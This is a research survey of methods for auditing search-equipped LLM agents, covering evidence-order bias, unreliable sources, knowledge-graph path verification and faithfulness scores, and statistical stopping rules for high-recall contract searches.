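In these tests, the search was already over, but Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, let agents continue searching after they saw the results. They invented small collections of documents so that the models could not already know the answers. One question is who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. On the first page of results, one document names the correct person, Ines Ashdown, another names Maren Morrow, and a third is neutral. Xiao and Yu swapped the first two documents and left everything else the same.

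Nine of the ten models gave the wrong name more often when the misleading document came first, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The tenth model had too many missing responses to tell whether order affected it. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Order therefore seems to matter more when an agent has to choose what to open. The comparison is not exact, because agents that search must also use some of their limited actions to find and open documents.

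A placebo matters less for these results than for the count of bridge documents, because drift would change some answers under either order but would not consistently favour the wrong name when the misleading document came first. Xiao and Yu measured the net difference over up to 200 invented collections for each model.

The models failed in different ways. With the misleading document first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs where it opened a document supporting the right one, but it gave the wrong name in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't open one. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong name in 66% of the 181 runs where it had opened a document supporting the right one. Requiring the agent to open both documents might therefore help Opus 5 but would probably do little for MiniMax.

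Some models often refused to choose a name. GLM-5 refused in 89% of runs, while Opus 5 refused in 3%. Refusing may be justified, because the agents had only three actions, enough for one search and two documents, and two contradictory documents give little reason to prefer either.

### Earlier work and the user's guess

Xiao and Yu also started the agent with a history of ten searches along a dead end and checked whether it moved to a productive line of search. To separate the effect of the dead end from the effect of a long history, they gave the same agent an equally long history of searches on unrelated topics.

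Qwen3-Next changed direction in every run without a history, in 87% of runs after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead end. Without the neutral history as a comparison, Xiao and Yu would have attributed the entire 76.5-point drop to the dead end, but 13 points came from having any history. Compared with the neutral history, the dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven other models and made almost no difference in MiniMax.

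In another test, the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points for six of nine models and did not detectably change for the other three, all Claude models. GPT-5.6 Luna often put the suggested name in its queries, and the share of its runs that returned any document with evidence against the guess fell by 55.5 points. GLM-5 found and opened such documents about as often as it did without the guess, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points.

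Telling the agents to look for evidence against the leading answer had mixed effects. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate, although it opened contrary evidence only slightly more often. MiniMax opened such evidence seven points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A manager who mentions in the prompt that there are "probably about 30" contracts could therefore affect the list, and a rule to search for counterexamples might not undo the effect. The company can check whether the remark changes the list by running its agent with and without it.

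Xiao and Yu's documents typically contain fewer than 20 words, and their search tool matches keywords, so the effects may differ in size for long contracts or better search engines.

### Unreliable and false documents

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) changed the quality of the evidence. The researchers replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. The model could make the document look untrustworthy, address an unrelated question, or contain factual errors. The researchers varied one property at a time, applying it to none, half or all of the documents. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

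The untrustworthy documents came from sites on a list of misleading and fake websites and had titles and a style to match. Search-R1 answered 78 to 80% of the questions correctly whether none, half or all of its documents looked untrustworthy. GPT-5-mini's behavior changed more. When every document looked untrustworthy, it declined to answer in 22.5% of runs at its low reasoning setting, up from 14%. At its high setting, it reached its limit of 100 searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32%.

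The documents that looked untrustworthy were still factually correct, so an agent could ignore the warning signs in this test without losing accuracy. Search-R1's steady accuracy shows that a source's appearance had little effect on it, but not how often this would lead it to a wrong answer. Rousseau and colleagues did not test documents that both looked untrustworthy and were wrong, where the warning signs would be most useful.

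False documents harmed some agents more than irrelevant ones did. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, answered wrongly in 33.8% of runs when all its documents were irrelevant and in 59.1% when all were false. On questions from Wikipedia, however, GPT-5-mini at its medium setting answered 60% correctly when every document was false. It must have relied on what it had learned in training, because almost no system answered newer and more obscure questions correctly under the same conditions.

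Scoring by accuracy alone penalises an agent that refuses to answer from bad evidence. Rousseau and colleagues propose a score that gives a refusal partial credit of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of trustworthy, relevant and factually correct documents. If all the documents are trustworthy and relevant but half are false, a refusal scores 0.5. An agent that uses up its searches gets the same credit, although it may have failed to stop rather than acted cautiously.

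The models in *DeepStress* are small or from 2025, and each search returned a single invented document. A current agent that sees 20 real results at once could compare sources in ways that these agents could not.

Amani and colleagues found that conversational agents tend to cite websites that are more prominent than the average site in their search results. The agents may prefer well-known names, or prominent sites may have better pages, so citations alone do not show how an agent weighs authority. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) sets out a way to separate these explanations. It gives models equally plausible but conflicting facts and varies whether the source is a newspaper, a government or social media, while controlling for the order in which the facts appear.

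The company could use the same method to test its rule for ranking sources. Its lawyers would write two versions of a termination clause for one supplier, label one "signed amendment" and the other "unsigned draft", and add both to a copy of the archive. In a second copy, they would swap only the labels. An agent that follows the rule should change its answer when the labels change. If it reports the same clause both times, something other than the label is determining its answer, perhaps the wording of the clause or its place in the results. The lawyers would need to run the agent several times on each copy, since a single change could be drift.

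## Checking paths through a knowledge graph

A program can check more of an agent's path through a knowledge graph than through documents, because each step in the graph follows a named relation between two entities. In a document search, someone usually has to judge whether a passage gave the agent a reason for its next query. But even in a graph, an agent can follow true relations and reach a correct answer that those relations do not support.

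### How an agent walks a graph

*Think-on-Graph* (2023) set the pattern for these agents. The agent starts from an entity named in the question and looks up that entity's relations in the graph. It keeps the few relations that look most useful, looks up the entities they lead to, and keeps the best few of those. Then it either answers or takes another step. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop of discovery and pruning that repeats up to a maximum depth.

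An agent that prunes paths as it searches a knowledge graph can discard the answer early. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses the question "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" The graph lists 97 winners. An agent that keeps only three loses every director who worked only with the other 94. Some entities appear to the model only as codes, such as m.0f4vbz for Adrien Brody, so it has no basis for keeping or dropping them. The agent may also decide from memory who is American, and wrongly include the British director Tom Hooper.

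The CCoR system prunes relations but not intermediate entities, and checks conditions such as nationality with a second walk through the graph. The depth limit still affects its answers. On ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-step questions, raising the limit from two steps to four increased the share of questions with a correct answer from 47.8% to 67.0%. Raising it to five reduced the share to 64.7%, although no question needed more than four steps.

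Two newer agents make more of these choices during the run. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (Polonuer, Vittor and colleagues, 2026) presents ARK, which has two tools: a text search over all entities and a list of one entity's neighbours. ARK has no preset depth, and it returns a ranked list of entities instead of an answer. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three components. One edits a small working copy of the graph, one walks through it, and one selects the text for the model that answers.

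| Choice | Think-on-Graph | ARK | CLAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to start | Entities in the question | Any entity that a text search returns | Entities whose names best match the question |
| Where to go next | The model picks relations, then entities | The model searches again or lists neighbours, with optional filters | Learned scores rank the edges, and the walker continues, goes back or stops |
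| What to drop | All but the best few candidates | Results below a cut-off | Edges that score less than they cost, and text that exceeds the budget |
| When to end | The model decides to answer, or reaches the depth limit | The model finishes, or reaches the step limit | All three components stop, or a budget runs out |

Each of these choices could have been different. For example, if ARK searches Marie Curie's neighbours for the word "husband" and Pierre Curie's description is only "French physicist", he may rank below the cut-off. Filtering by the relation "spouse" would have found him.

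### What budgets fix in advance

CLAUSE sets budgets for three things: edits to the working graph, steps, and tokens of selected text. An operator can set each budget as a cap or as a price. With a price, the software makes an edit only if its gain is positive:

gain = score of the edge − price × cost of the edit

Adding an edge counts as one edit, so an edge with a score of 0.3 enters the working graph if the penalty per edit is 0.2 but not if it is 0.4. An auditor needs to know the penalty because it can change the path even when the question and the knowledge graph stay the same.

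By default, CLAUSE limits the walk to four hops and the selected text to 512 tokens. These budgets limit how far the agent may go, but not which relations it may follow. They also need to be enforced, because when Zhao and colleagues tested the learned behaviour under tight limits on edges and steps, its feasibility rate (how often it stayed within those limits) was only 0.34. Even with enforcement, a run can exceed the edge budget by its last edit, because the published procedure checks the budget after each edit.

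### Four checks on one question

Take the question "In which country was Marie Curie's husband born?" A proper path has three edges:

(Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) → (Pierre Curie, place of birth, Paris) → (Paris, country, France)

An agent could also reach France in one step:

(Marie Curie, country of citizenship, France)

The second path is spurious. It leads to the right answer, but says nothing about her husband or his birth.

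| Check | Spouse, place of birth, country | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Every edge exists | Pass | Pass |
| The relations match the question | Pass | Fail |
| The path suffices for the answer | Pass | Fail |
| No permitted path gives a conflicting answer | Pass, if the graph gives him one birthplace | Pass, because the proper path also ends in France |

For the first check, a program looks up each triple in the version of the graph that the agent used. It must also check the direction, since (France, country, Paris) is a different claim from (Paris, country, France).

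The second check needs a list of acceptable relation patterns for the question, which here is "spouse, place of birth, country". A person has to write or approve the pattern before a program can compare the agent's path with it. A search policy that only lists permitted relations would not catch the spurious path if "country of citizenship" were permitted because other questions need it.

To test sufficiency, the program confirms that the path ends at the answer and that each condition in the question is covered by an edge. Liu, Zhou and Wang give this example: "What team with fight song Bow Down to Washington did Nate Robinson play for?" Two relations lead from Robinson to eight teams, so this path alone is not sufficient. CCoR adds the fight song as a condition, which leaves one team, Washington Huskies football. Think-on-Graph and a similar agent, Plan-on-Graph, each made at least 30 model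 calls and answered "University of Washington".

The last check runs every permitted pattern and compares the answers. If the graph also stores a direct "country of birth" for Pierre Curie, that value should match the answer from the longer path. In the contract graph, the path from a contract to its template to the no-notice clause passes the first check, but a program that also follows "amended by" may find a side letter requiring 60 days' notice, which conflicts with the clause.

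An auditor can expose many spurious paths by following the same relations from another starting point. For Marie Curie, "spouse, place of birth, country" happens to lead to the same country as her citizenship. For Elizabeth II, the same relations lead through Prince Philip and Corfu to Greece, while her citizenship leads to the United Kingdom.

Several research methods do not distinguish between such paths. *Follow the Path* (2025) collects the shortest paths between the entities in a question and the correct answer, on the grounds that shorter paths are more likely to be meaningful. For the Curie question, that rule would select her citizenship. *Reward on Path* (2026) tries to learn the difference. Its example is a question that asks for a newspaper's language and specifies where the newspaper circulates. One path goes directly to the language and skips the condition about circulation.

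*HiddenPathQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. The wrong answers are entities of the same type as the right one and lie within three steps in the graph, so an agent can rule them out only by using the chain of relations.

### Whether the answer came from the graph

A path can pass all four checks even if the model could have answered from memory. Some agents also fall back on memory explicitly. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that Think-on-Graph can do this when it reaches its depth limit.

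Liu, Zhou and Wang propose the Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR) to measure how often this happens. Each answer gets a weight w of 1 if it comes entirely from running a query on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies candidates and the model chooses among them from its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answers from memory. For N questions,

KGR = (1/N) Σ w_i

Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

F1 measures how well the answers match the correct ones. If six of ten answers come from the graph, two are mixed and two come from memory, KGR is 0.7, because each mixed answer counts as half. Multiplying that by an F1 of 0.8 gives a Faithful-F1 of 0.56.

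The table gives results on ComplexWebQuestions with GPT-4.1-mini, as percentages.

| Method | F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no graph | 35.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

The two older agents got most of their F1 score without much help from the graph, since the model alone scored 35.2. On WebQSP, a set of simpler questions, KGR was 56.5 for Think-on-Graph and 90.4 for CCoR.

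KGR records which part of the system produced the answer, but not whether the path was a good one, so an answer obtained by querying Marie Curie's citizenship would get full weight. Faithful-F1 is also flawed because it multiplies two averages. Suppose half the answers come from the graph and are wrong, and the other half come from memory and are right. KGR and F1 are both 0.5, so Faithful-F1 is 0.25, even though no answer from the graph was correct. An auditor should score each answer on both source and correctness before averaging.

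*Graph Explorer* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) scores agents under two rules. Under "best effort", an agent that runs out of steps may still guess. Under "finish or fail", it must query the graph at least once and finish within its step limit. Before training on valid graph walks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.2% under "best effort" and 14.4% under "finish or fail" on 1,000 questions from ComplexWebQuestions. After training, it scored 78.4% and 74.0%. The stricter rule excludes last-minute guesses, but an agent could still make one query and then answer from memory.

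Having the model label the source of each claim helps only partly. In *KG-TRACES* (2025), the model tags each claim as taken from the graph or inferred. A judge found that the supplied paths supported only 81.0% of the claims tagged as taken from the graph.

### Changing the triples

A more direct test is to change the graph and see whether the answer changes. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models 125 questions, each with about 50 triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. A strict prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, while a permissive one let them add their own knowledge. Canedo then replaced each question's triples with those for another question. The answers are scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

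| Triples supplied | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| For the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| For another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | Not tested |

The scores can be compared only within a column, because the two prompts produce answers in different formats and the scoring program is sensitive to format.

With the wrong triples and the permissive prompt, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Almost all of their overall score of 0.231 therefore came from memory. Models have no such memory of a company's private graph. Canedo also notes that the models gave no sign that the triples were wrong.

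Canedo also kept the path to the answer and replaced only the triples around it. In four models, F1 changed by 0.003, but the share of cited triples that matched the supplied ones fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. An auditor who scored only the answers would miss that decline.

An earlier version of the experiment was misleading because it varied both the prompt and the triples. Canedo had compared the strict prompt with triples against a looser prompt without them, and the graph appeared to make answers worse on questions that needed three or four steps. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the graph helped on questions of up to three steps, and the result for four was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the first finding.

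Canedo selected the triples for these tests using the correct query for each question, so the models did not search. The results show whether a model uses a path it is given, but not whether it would have found that path. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that searches. They hid the relations used in an expert's query from the lists the agent was given, but left the graph unchanged. The agent's score fell from 73.7% to 6.0%, so it could rarely use memory or another route in place of the hidden relations.

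For the Curie question, an auditor could copy the graph and change Pierre Curie's place of birth from Paris to Vienna. An agent that follows the proper path should now answer "Austria", while one that relies on memory or on Marie Curie's citizenship will still answer "France". Changing her citizenship in a second copy would show which of those two the agent relies on. As with deleted documents, the auditor also needs to rerun the agent on the unchanged graph for comparison.

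### A guarantee for sets of paths

*Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returns a set of paths with a stated chance of containing a right answer, instead of checking one path. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from questions with known answers.

A trained network first gives every path p a score V(p), where lower is better. For each of n calibration questions, the program finds the best-scoring path that ends at a correct answer:

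S(q) = min V(p), over the retrieved paths p that end at a correct answer

If the search found no such path, S(q) is infinite. The threshold τ is the score at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ when the scores are in ascending order, where α is the risk that the user accepts. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.3, τ is the 70th lowest score. For a new question, the program keeps every path that scores τ or less. The guarantee is

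P(the set contains a path that ends at a correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee assumes that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration questions and the new one would not change their joint probabilities. Questions drawn at random from one pool satisfy this. If the company calibrates on questions about logistics suppliers and then asks about software licences, the guarantee no longer applies.

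Lin and colleagues set one threshold for whole paths because separate thresholds at each hop break the assumption. Their example is "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" If the first threshold drops Christopher Nolan, the second hop can't reach University College London. The set of scores at the second hop therefore depends on the first threshold, which depends on all the calibration questions.

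At α = 0.3 on WebQSP, the sets contained a correct answer for 76.8% of the questions and held 17.8 answers on average. An earlier method with thresholds at each hop reached 72.3% with an average of 98.8 answers. Lin and colleagues report no results for α below 0.3, so the strongest guarantee they tested was 70%. The search also limits the guarantee, because if it finds no correct path for 20% of questions, no threshold can raise coverage above 80%.

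For an audit, the definition of a correct path matters most. Any path that ends at a correct answer counts, so a set that contained only Marie Curie's citizenship would satisfy the guarantee. One correct answer is also enough, so a set that included only one of the 30 qualifying contracts would count as a success. The probability is an average over questions, so coverage can be much lower for a particular kind of question.

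### Errors that path checks miss

All these checks compare the path with the graph, but the graph may be wrong. Suppose the company used a language model to build its graph from the contracts, and the model wrongly labeled "immediately upon material breach" as a no-notice clause. Every edge on the agent's path would exist and the relations would match the question, but the answer would be false. To catch this, a lawyer must read at least a sample of the texts that the triples came from.

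A triple can also be true but unsuitable for the question. Marie Curie was born in 1867 in Warsaw, which was then under Russian rule and is now in Poland. The path "place of birth, country" gives Poland, which may not be what the user meant.

Missing triples are harder to notice. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that an empty result may be the correct answer, but may also come from a misread question or a gap in the graph. A non-empty result can also be incomplete. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, CLAUSE answers the question "Who co-starred with Brian Backer?" with two actors from the film *Moving Violations*. Backer also appeared with Sean Penn and others in *Fast Times at Ridgemont High*. The path to the two actors is valid, but an auditor cannot tell from it whether the graph lacks the other film or the agent stopped too soon.

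To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know what the agent saw and rejected. The published procedure for CLAUSE returns the final working graph, the paths and the selected text, but not the edges it considered and left out. Display limits can also prevent the agent from seeing an edge at all. When Chen and colleagues converted experts' queries into steps for their agent, about a quarter of those for ComplexWebQuestions required an entity or relation that the agent's shortened view did not show. An auditor with a saved copy of the graph can list every neighbour the agent might have visited, but can't recover the scores or the shortened lists unless the software logged them.

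## Deciding when a search may stop

Whether an agent may stop depends on what the search is for. An agent naming the party of Hawaii's sixth governor needs enough evidence for one answer, and after two reliable pages it gains little by reading ten more. If the agent has to list every contract that allows termination without notice, it needs to find nearly all of them, and the company using it cannot tell from the 30 contracts the agent has found how many it has missed.

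### Why a run of irrelevant documents is not enough

Systematic reviewers often let software rank their records by likely relevance, read from the top and stop before the end. A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) simulated several rules on 21 sets of records from finished reviews, 100 times each, with a target of 95% recall. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row missed the target in 39% of runs. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that recall under this rule was as low as 53% at the 5th percentile.

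Some reviewers instead estimate the number of relevant records from a random sample at the start, and stop when they have found that many. Suppose 500 of 20,000 records are relevant and reviewers draw a random sample of 1,000 records. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate that chance errors in the estimate would make reviewers stop before reaching 95% recall 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, they would read all 20,000 records without finding as many relevant ones as they had estimated.

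Readers often cannot tell which stopping rule a review used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 reviews in which software excluded records that nobody had read, and 57 of those reviews did not specify when the reading stopped.

### Sampling the unread contracts

A random sample of the unread documents gives a firmer basis for stopping. Suppose the company asks a broader question, such as which contracts renew automatically. The agent has read 2,000 contracts and found 400 that do, and 10,000 remain unread. The software draws 300 of the unread contracts at random, a lawyer reads them, and none renews automatically.

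If K of the N unread contracts qualify, the probability that a random sample of n contains none of them is

P(none) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n contracts from N. With N = 10,000 and n = 300, the probability is 5.1% if K is 97 and just under 5% if K is 98. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agent missed at most 97 contracts. Recall is then at least 400/497, or 80.5%. The confidence belongs to the procedure: if the company used it many times, the limit would be too low in at most 5% of cases.

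Callaghan and Müller-Hansen turn this reasoning into a test of a target τ that the reviewers choose in advance. First they calculate the smallest number of relevant documents that could have been left at the start of sampling if recall is still below the target:

K_target = ⌊r_seen/τ − r_before + 1⌋

Here r_before is the number of relevant documents found before the sample, r_seen also includes those in the sample, and the brackets mean rounding down. The number of relevant documents in a random sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The test uses it to find the probability of a sample with k or fewer relevant documents, where k is the number actually found:

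p = P(X ≤ k), with X ~ Hypergeometric(N, K_target, n)

The reviewers may stop if p is below 0.05. For a recall target of 80%, K_target is 101 and p is 0.045, so the search may stop. For a target of 95%, K_target is 22 and p is 0.51, so a sample of 300 is far too small. To stop at that target, the lawyer would have to read about 1,270 contracts and find none that qualify. One qualifying contract among the 300 would lower the guaranteed recall from 80% to about 72%.

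In the simulations, this test missed the 95% target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. The rule of 50 in a row saved 41%, but much of that saving came from stopping too early.

The test needs a much larger sample when relevant documents are rare. In the careful run, the agent opened 85 contracts and found 30 with the no-notice clause, which left 11,915 unopened. If the lawyer sampled 300 of those and found none with the clause, the agent could still have missed up to 116, so recall might be as low as 20%. To establish recall of at least 95%, the lawyer would need to sample about 9,250 and find none.

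Even a cleverer audit must do most of this inspection. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that any valid audit that rules out m missed documents among N₀ excluded ones must inspect on the order of N₀/m of them, even if it adapts as it goes. The company can, however, shrink the pool for reasons unrelated to the search. For example, if it has no interest in expired contracts, it can remove them before drawing the sample.

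They also warn that missing only a few relevant documents does not guarantee high recall. If 1% of a collection is relevant and the missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could still be as low as 50%.

### What breaks the guarantee

Under the company's policy, the agent must search further and draw a new sample whenever a sample contains a qualifying contract. This gives the agent several chances to draw a sample without one by luck. If 100 qualifying contracts remain among 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 4.7% chance of containing none. If the extra searches find nothing, the chance that at least one of five samples contains none is about 21%.

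Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not solve this problem formally, although their simulations suggest it did little harm in their setting. A simple remedy is to record a maximum number of draws in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With five draws and a permitted error of 1% for each, the lawyer would have to read about 460 contracts per draw to get the same limit of 97. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the search method and the audit rule to be fixed before anyone sees the audit labels. An agent that changes its queries after seeing a sample therefore needs a fresh sample for the new search.

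The 300 contracts must also be a random sample, not the next 300 in the search engine's ranking or 300 that the agent picks. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested a version that treats the most recently read documents as if they were a random sample. It missed the 95% target in under 1% of runs, because their software kept choosing documents at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones. A search agent might not do this. If its queries miss the contracts that say "at will", the last 300 results could all be irrelevant while dozens of qualifying contracts remain unread. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, in general, labels from inside the retrieved set cannot support any useful limit on what lies outside it.

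Reading errors also weaken the result. If the lawyer recognises only 80% of qualifying contracts, a clean sample of 300 allows for about 122 missed contracts instead of 97, and guaranteed recall falls to about 77%. If 40 of the agent's 400 finds were also wrong, recall would fall to about 75%. The problem is worse if the agent reads the sample itself, because an agent that does not know that "at will" satisfies the definition will overlook those contracts in the sample just as it did in the search, and the sample will look clean however many there are.

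Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend the method to the retrieval step of language-model systems. They sample pairs of a question and a passage that the search engine did not return for it, and a person labels whether the passage contains evidence needed for the answer. This gives an upper limit on how much evidence the searches missed across a set of questions, but does not cover evidence that the model was given but did not use. They suggest setting separate limits for individual questions or measuring recall directly, because needed passages are rare in a large collection.

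### Choosing the targets first

A target-set method takes its random sample before the search. A lawyer reads contracts drawn at random from all 12,000 until finding ten that qualify, and keeps those ten secret from the agent. The agent then searches as usual, and the software lets it stop once it has found all ten.

If an agent has found a share r of the qualifying contracts, the probability that it has found all ten targets, chosen at random from those contracts, is about r¹⁰. For r = 0.74 this is 4.9%, so stopping when the agent finds the tenth target gives recall of at least about 74% with 95% confidence. The software can check for the targets after every contract without weakening this guarantee, because the lawyer fixed them at the start. The agent must not have access to the list of targets, and the stopping rule must not change how it searches.

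If 480 of the 12,000 contracts qualify, the lawyer will have to read about 250 on average to find ten. If only 30 qualify, the average is almost 3,900. The planted contracts described earlier take less work, but they cannot support the same guarantee because lawyers wrote them instead of drawing them at random from the real contracts.

### Whether one more document is worth reading

When the company needs a single decision, a recall target can require far too much reading. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, give the example of a patent examiner, who can reject an application after finding one earlier document that describes the invention. The decision would be the same if the examiner went on to find 95% of such documents.

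They compare the expected gain from the next document with the cost of reading it. Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether a side letter changes contract 0932. Let b be the probability that the letter exists, M the loss from overlooking it and F the loss from wrongly assuming that there is one. If the lawyer could learn the truth before deciding, the average gain would be

EVPI = min(b × M, (1 − b) × F)

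which economists call the expected value of perfect information. With b = 10%, M = £20,000 and F = £5,000, it is £2,000. No search is worth more than that.

Reading a single document is worth less. Suppose the probability that the letter exists, b, is 10%, and that if it exists, the next document has a 5% chance of being it. The chance of finding the letter there is then 0.5%, and the expected gain is 0.5% of £20,000, or £100. If reading a document costs £50, the lawyer should continue. Each document that isn't the letter lowers b. If the 5% stays constant, b falls to 4.9% after 15 such documents and the expected gain falls to £49, so the lawyer should stop.

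Fletcher and Stevenson use a stricter rule, which multiplies the EVPI by the chance of finding the letter in the next document. Here that gives 0.5% of £2,000, or £10, so the lawyer would stop at once. But the £2,000 already includes the 10% chance that the letter exists, so the rule counts that uncertainty twice and can stop a worthwhile search. Their policies still generally achieved higher net utility than recall-based rules on patent searches and medical reviews, under the costs and payoffs Fletcher and Stevenson chose.

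An auditor can examine the calculation because the company can file M, F and the cost of reading before the run. The probabilities are harder to defend because few agents produce reliable ones, so researchers have tried stopping signals that software can measure more directly.

### Stopping when the evidence covers the question

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks whether the agent has found evidence for each step that a question requires. The Hawaii question has two steps, identifying the sixth governor and then finding that person's party. Before the search starts, a model writes a claim for each step. After every search, a small verifier model compares the new sentences with each claim and labels the support as a match, partial or absent. The software ends the search when every claim has a match, without any change to the agent itself.

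Roh and Han tested this on three sets of questions that need several facts, with a collection that always contained the evidence. Their agent used a 3-billion-parameter model and could search up to eight times. Without HALT, it used all eight searches on 78 to 88% of the questions. HALT reduced the number of searches by 20 to 45% when the claims came from the benchmark's annotations, but only by 2 to 18% when a model had to write them from the question. In five of the six comparisons, the results ruled out a loss of more than two percentage points in accuracy. In the sixth, accuracy fell by 0.9 points and a larger loss remained possible.

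A 7-billion-parameter agent had the opposite problem of stopping too early. It nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51 to 79% of questions it stopped before every claim had a match. SeekBench's experts also found many answers that agents gave before they had good evidence. On one question set, Roh and Han made the agent continue in 511 such runs until every claim had a match or the budget ran out. Accuracy rose from 16.2 to 32.3%. Letting the same runs use the full budget gave 31.1%, so most of the gain came from searching more. The verifier identified the runs that needed more searching and ended them before they used the full budget.

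The verifier also makes mistakes. When Roh and Han gave it claims from a different question, it still stopped 19.6% of the searches on one set, compared with 67.6% with the right claims. When the agent searched all of Wikipedia, where it often failed to find the evidence, HALT stopped only 6.4% of the searches. Accuracy was 39.1% on the questions where HALT stopped the search, compared with 10.9% overall.

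A HALT stop is easier to check than an agent's remark that it has enough, because an auditor can read the claims, the matching sentences and the labels. The method suits facts that a sentence in the documents can state. For contract 0932, one claim would be "no later amendment removes the clause", and there may be no sentence that supports it. The agent would have to open every amendment, so the stopping rule would need to check which files it has opened rather than which claims have support.

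### A utility threshold used in training

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, score each search by what it added:

U = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness

Novelty is high if the new passages differ from those the agent had already retrieved, so it would be low for the repeated queries common in real sessions. Effectiveness measures how much the new passages raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Both range roughly from 0 to 1, and ρ sets their relative weight. If U stays below a threshold for a set number of consecutive searches, the software prompts the agent to stop. If recent searches were useful but the model's probability of giving the correct answer is still low when the agent tries to stop, the software prompts it to search once more.

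Because judging effectiveness requires the correct answer, the software can apply this rule only in training. Xiong and colleagues gradually remove the messages until the agent searches without them. Across seven question sets, their 7-billion-parameter agent answered 47.9% of questions correctly, 9.4 points more than one version of Search-R1. The best comparable agent, another version of Search-R1 with the same number of parameters, averaged 43.1%, which reduces the lead to 4.8 points. In the 3-billion-parameter agent, removing the control over stopping and continuing reduced accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0%.

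They also changed when the smaller agent stopped searching. On questions needing several facts, adding one more search after the agent had decided to answer lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 38.1%, while removing its last search lowered it to 29.4%. On average, then, the agent stopped at a good point. But an agent that had learned to search about twice on such questions might do as well in this test. The log of a live run contains no utility score or threshold, so an auditor cannot check whether the agent stopped because its last searches added little.

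### Judging a source useless and searching on

To find out what an agent's decision to stop depends on, an experimenter has to vary the evidence while holding other things constant. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, did this with a search tool they could make fail. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent could take up to eight actions, including answering. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question.

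The tool either worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or began to fail at the third result. An agent that always gave up early would do badly when the tool recovered, and one that never gave up would waste its budget when the tool kept failing.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the agent's judgement of each result separately from its next action. After each result, they copied the conversation, asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that the original run continued without the question. When they compared these answers with the judgements that open models wrote in their reasoning, the two agreed 87 to 96% of the time.

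The seven agents used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1. Where Zhang and colleagues recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and Qwen3-8B did so on one of 292. Most of the other runs continued until the search budget ran out.

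Continuing to search was rarely better than answering. When the software forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer from memory after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. When it was not forced, it answered only one of them. The smaller models were right 15 to 17% of the time if they answered at that point and at most 7% if they continued. Overestimating the next search's chance of success explains only part of why the models kept searching. Llama's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

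### Comparing stops at the same step

If agents answer more often after five useless results than after one, the results may not be the reason, because those agents have also taken more actions. An agent that always answers at its sixth action would show the same pattern without looking at the results.

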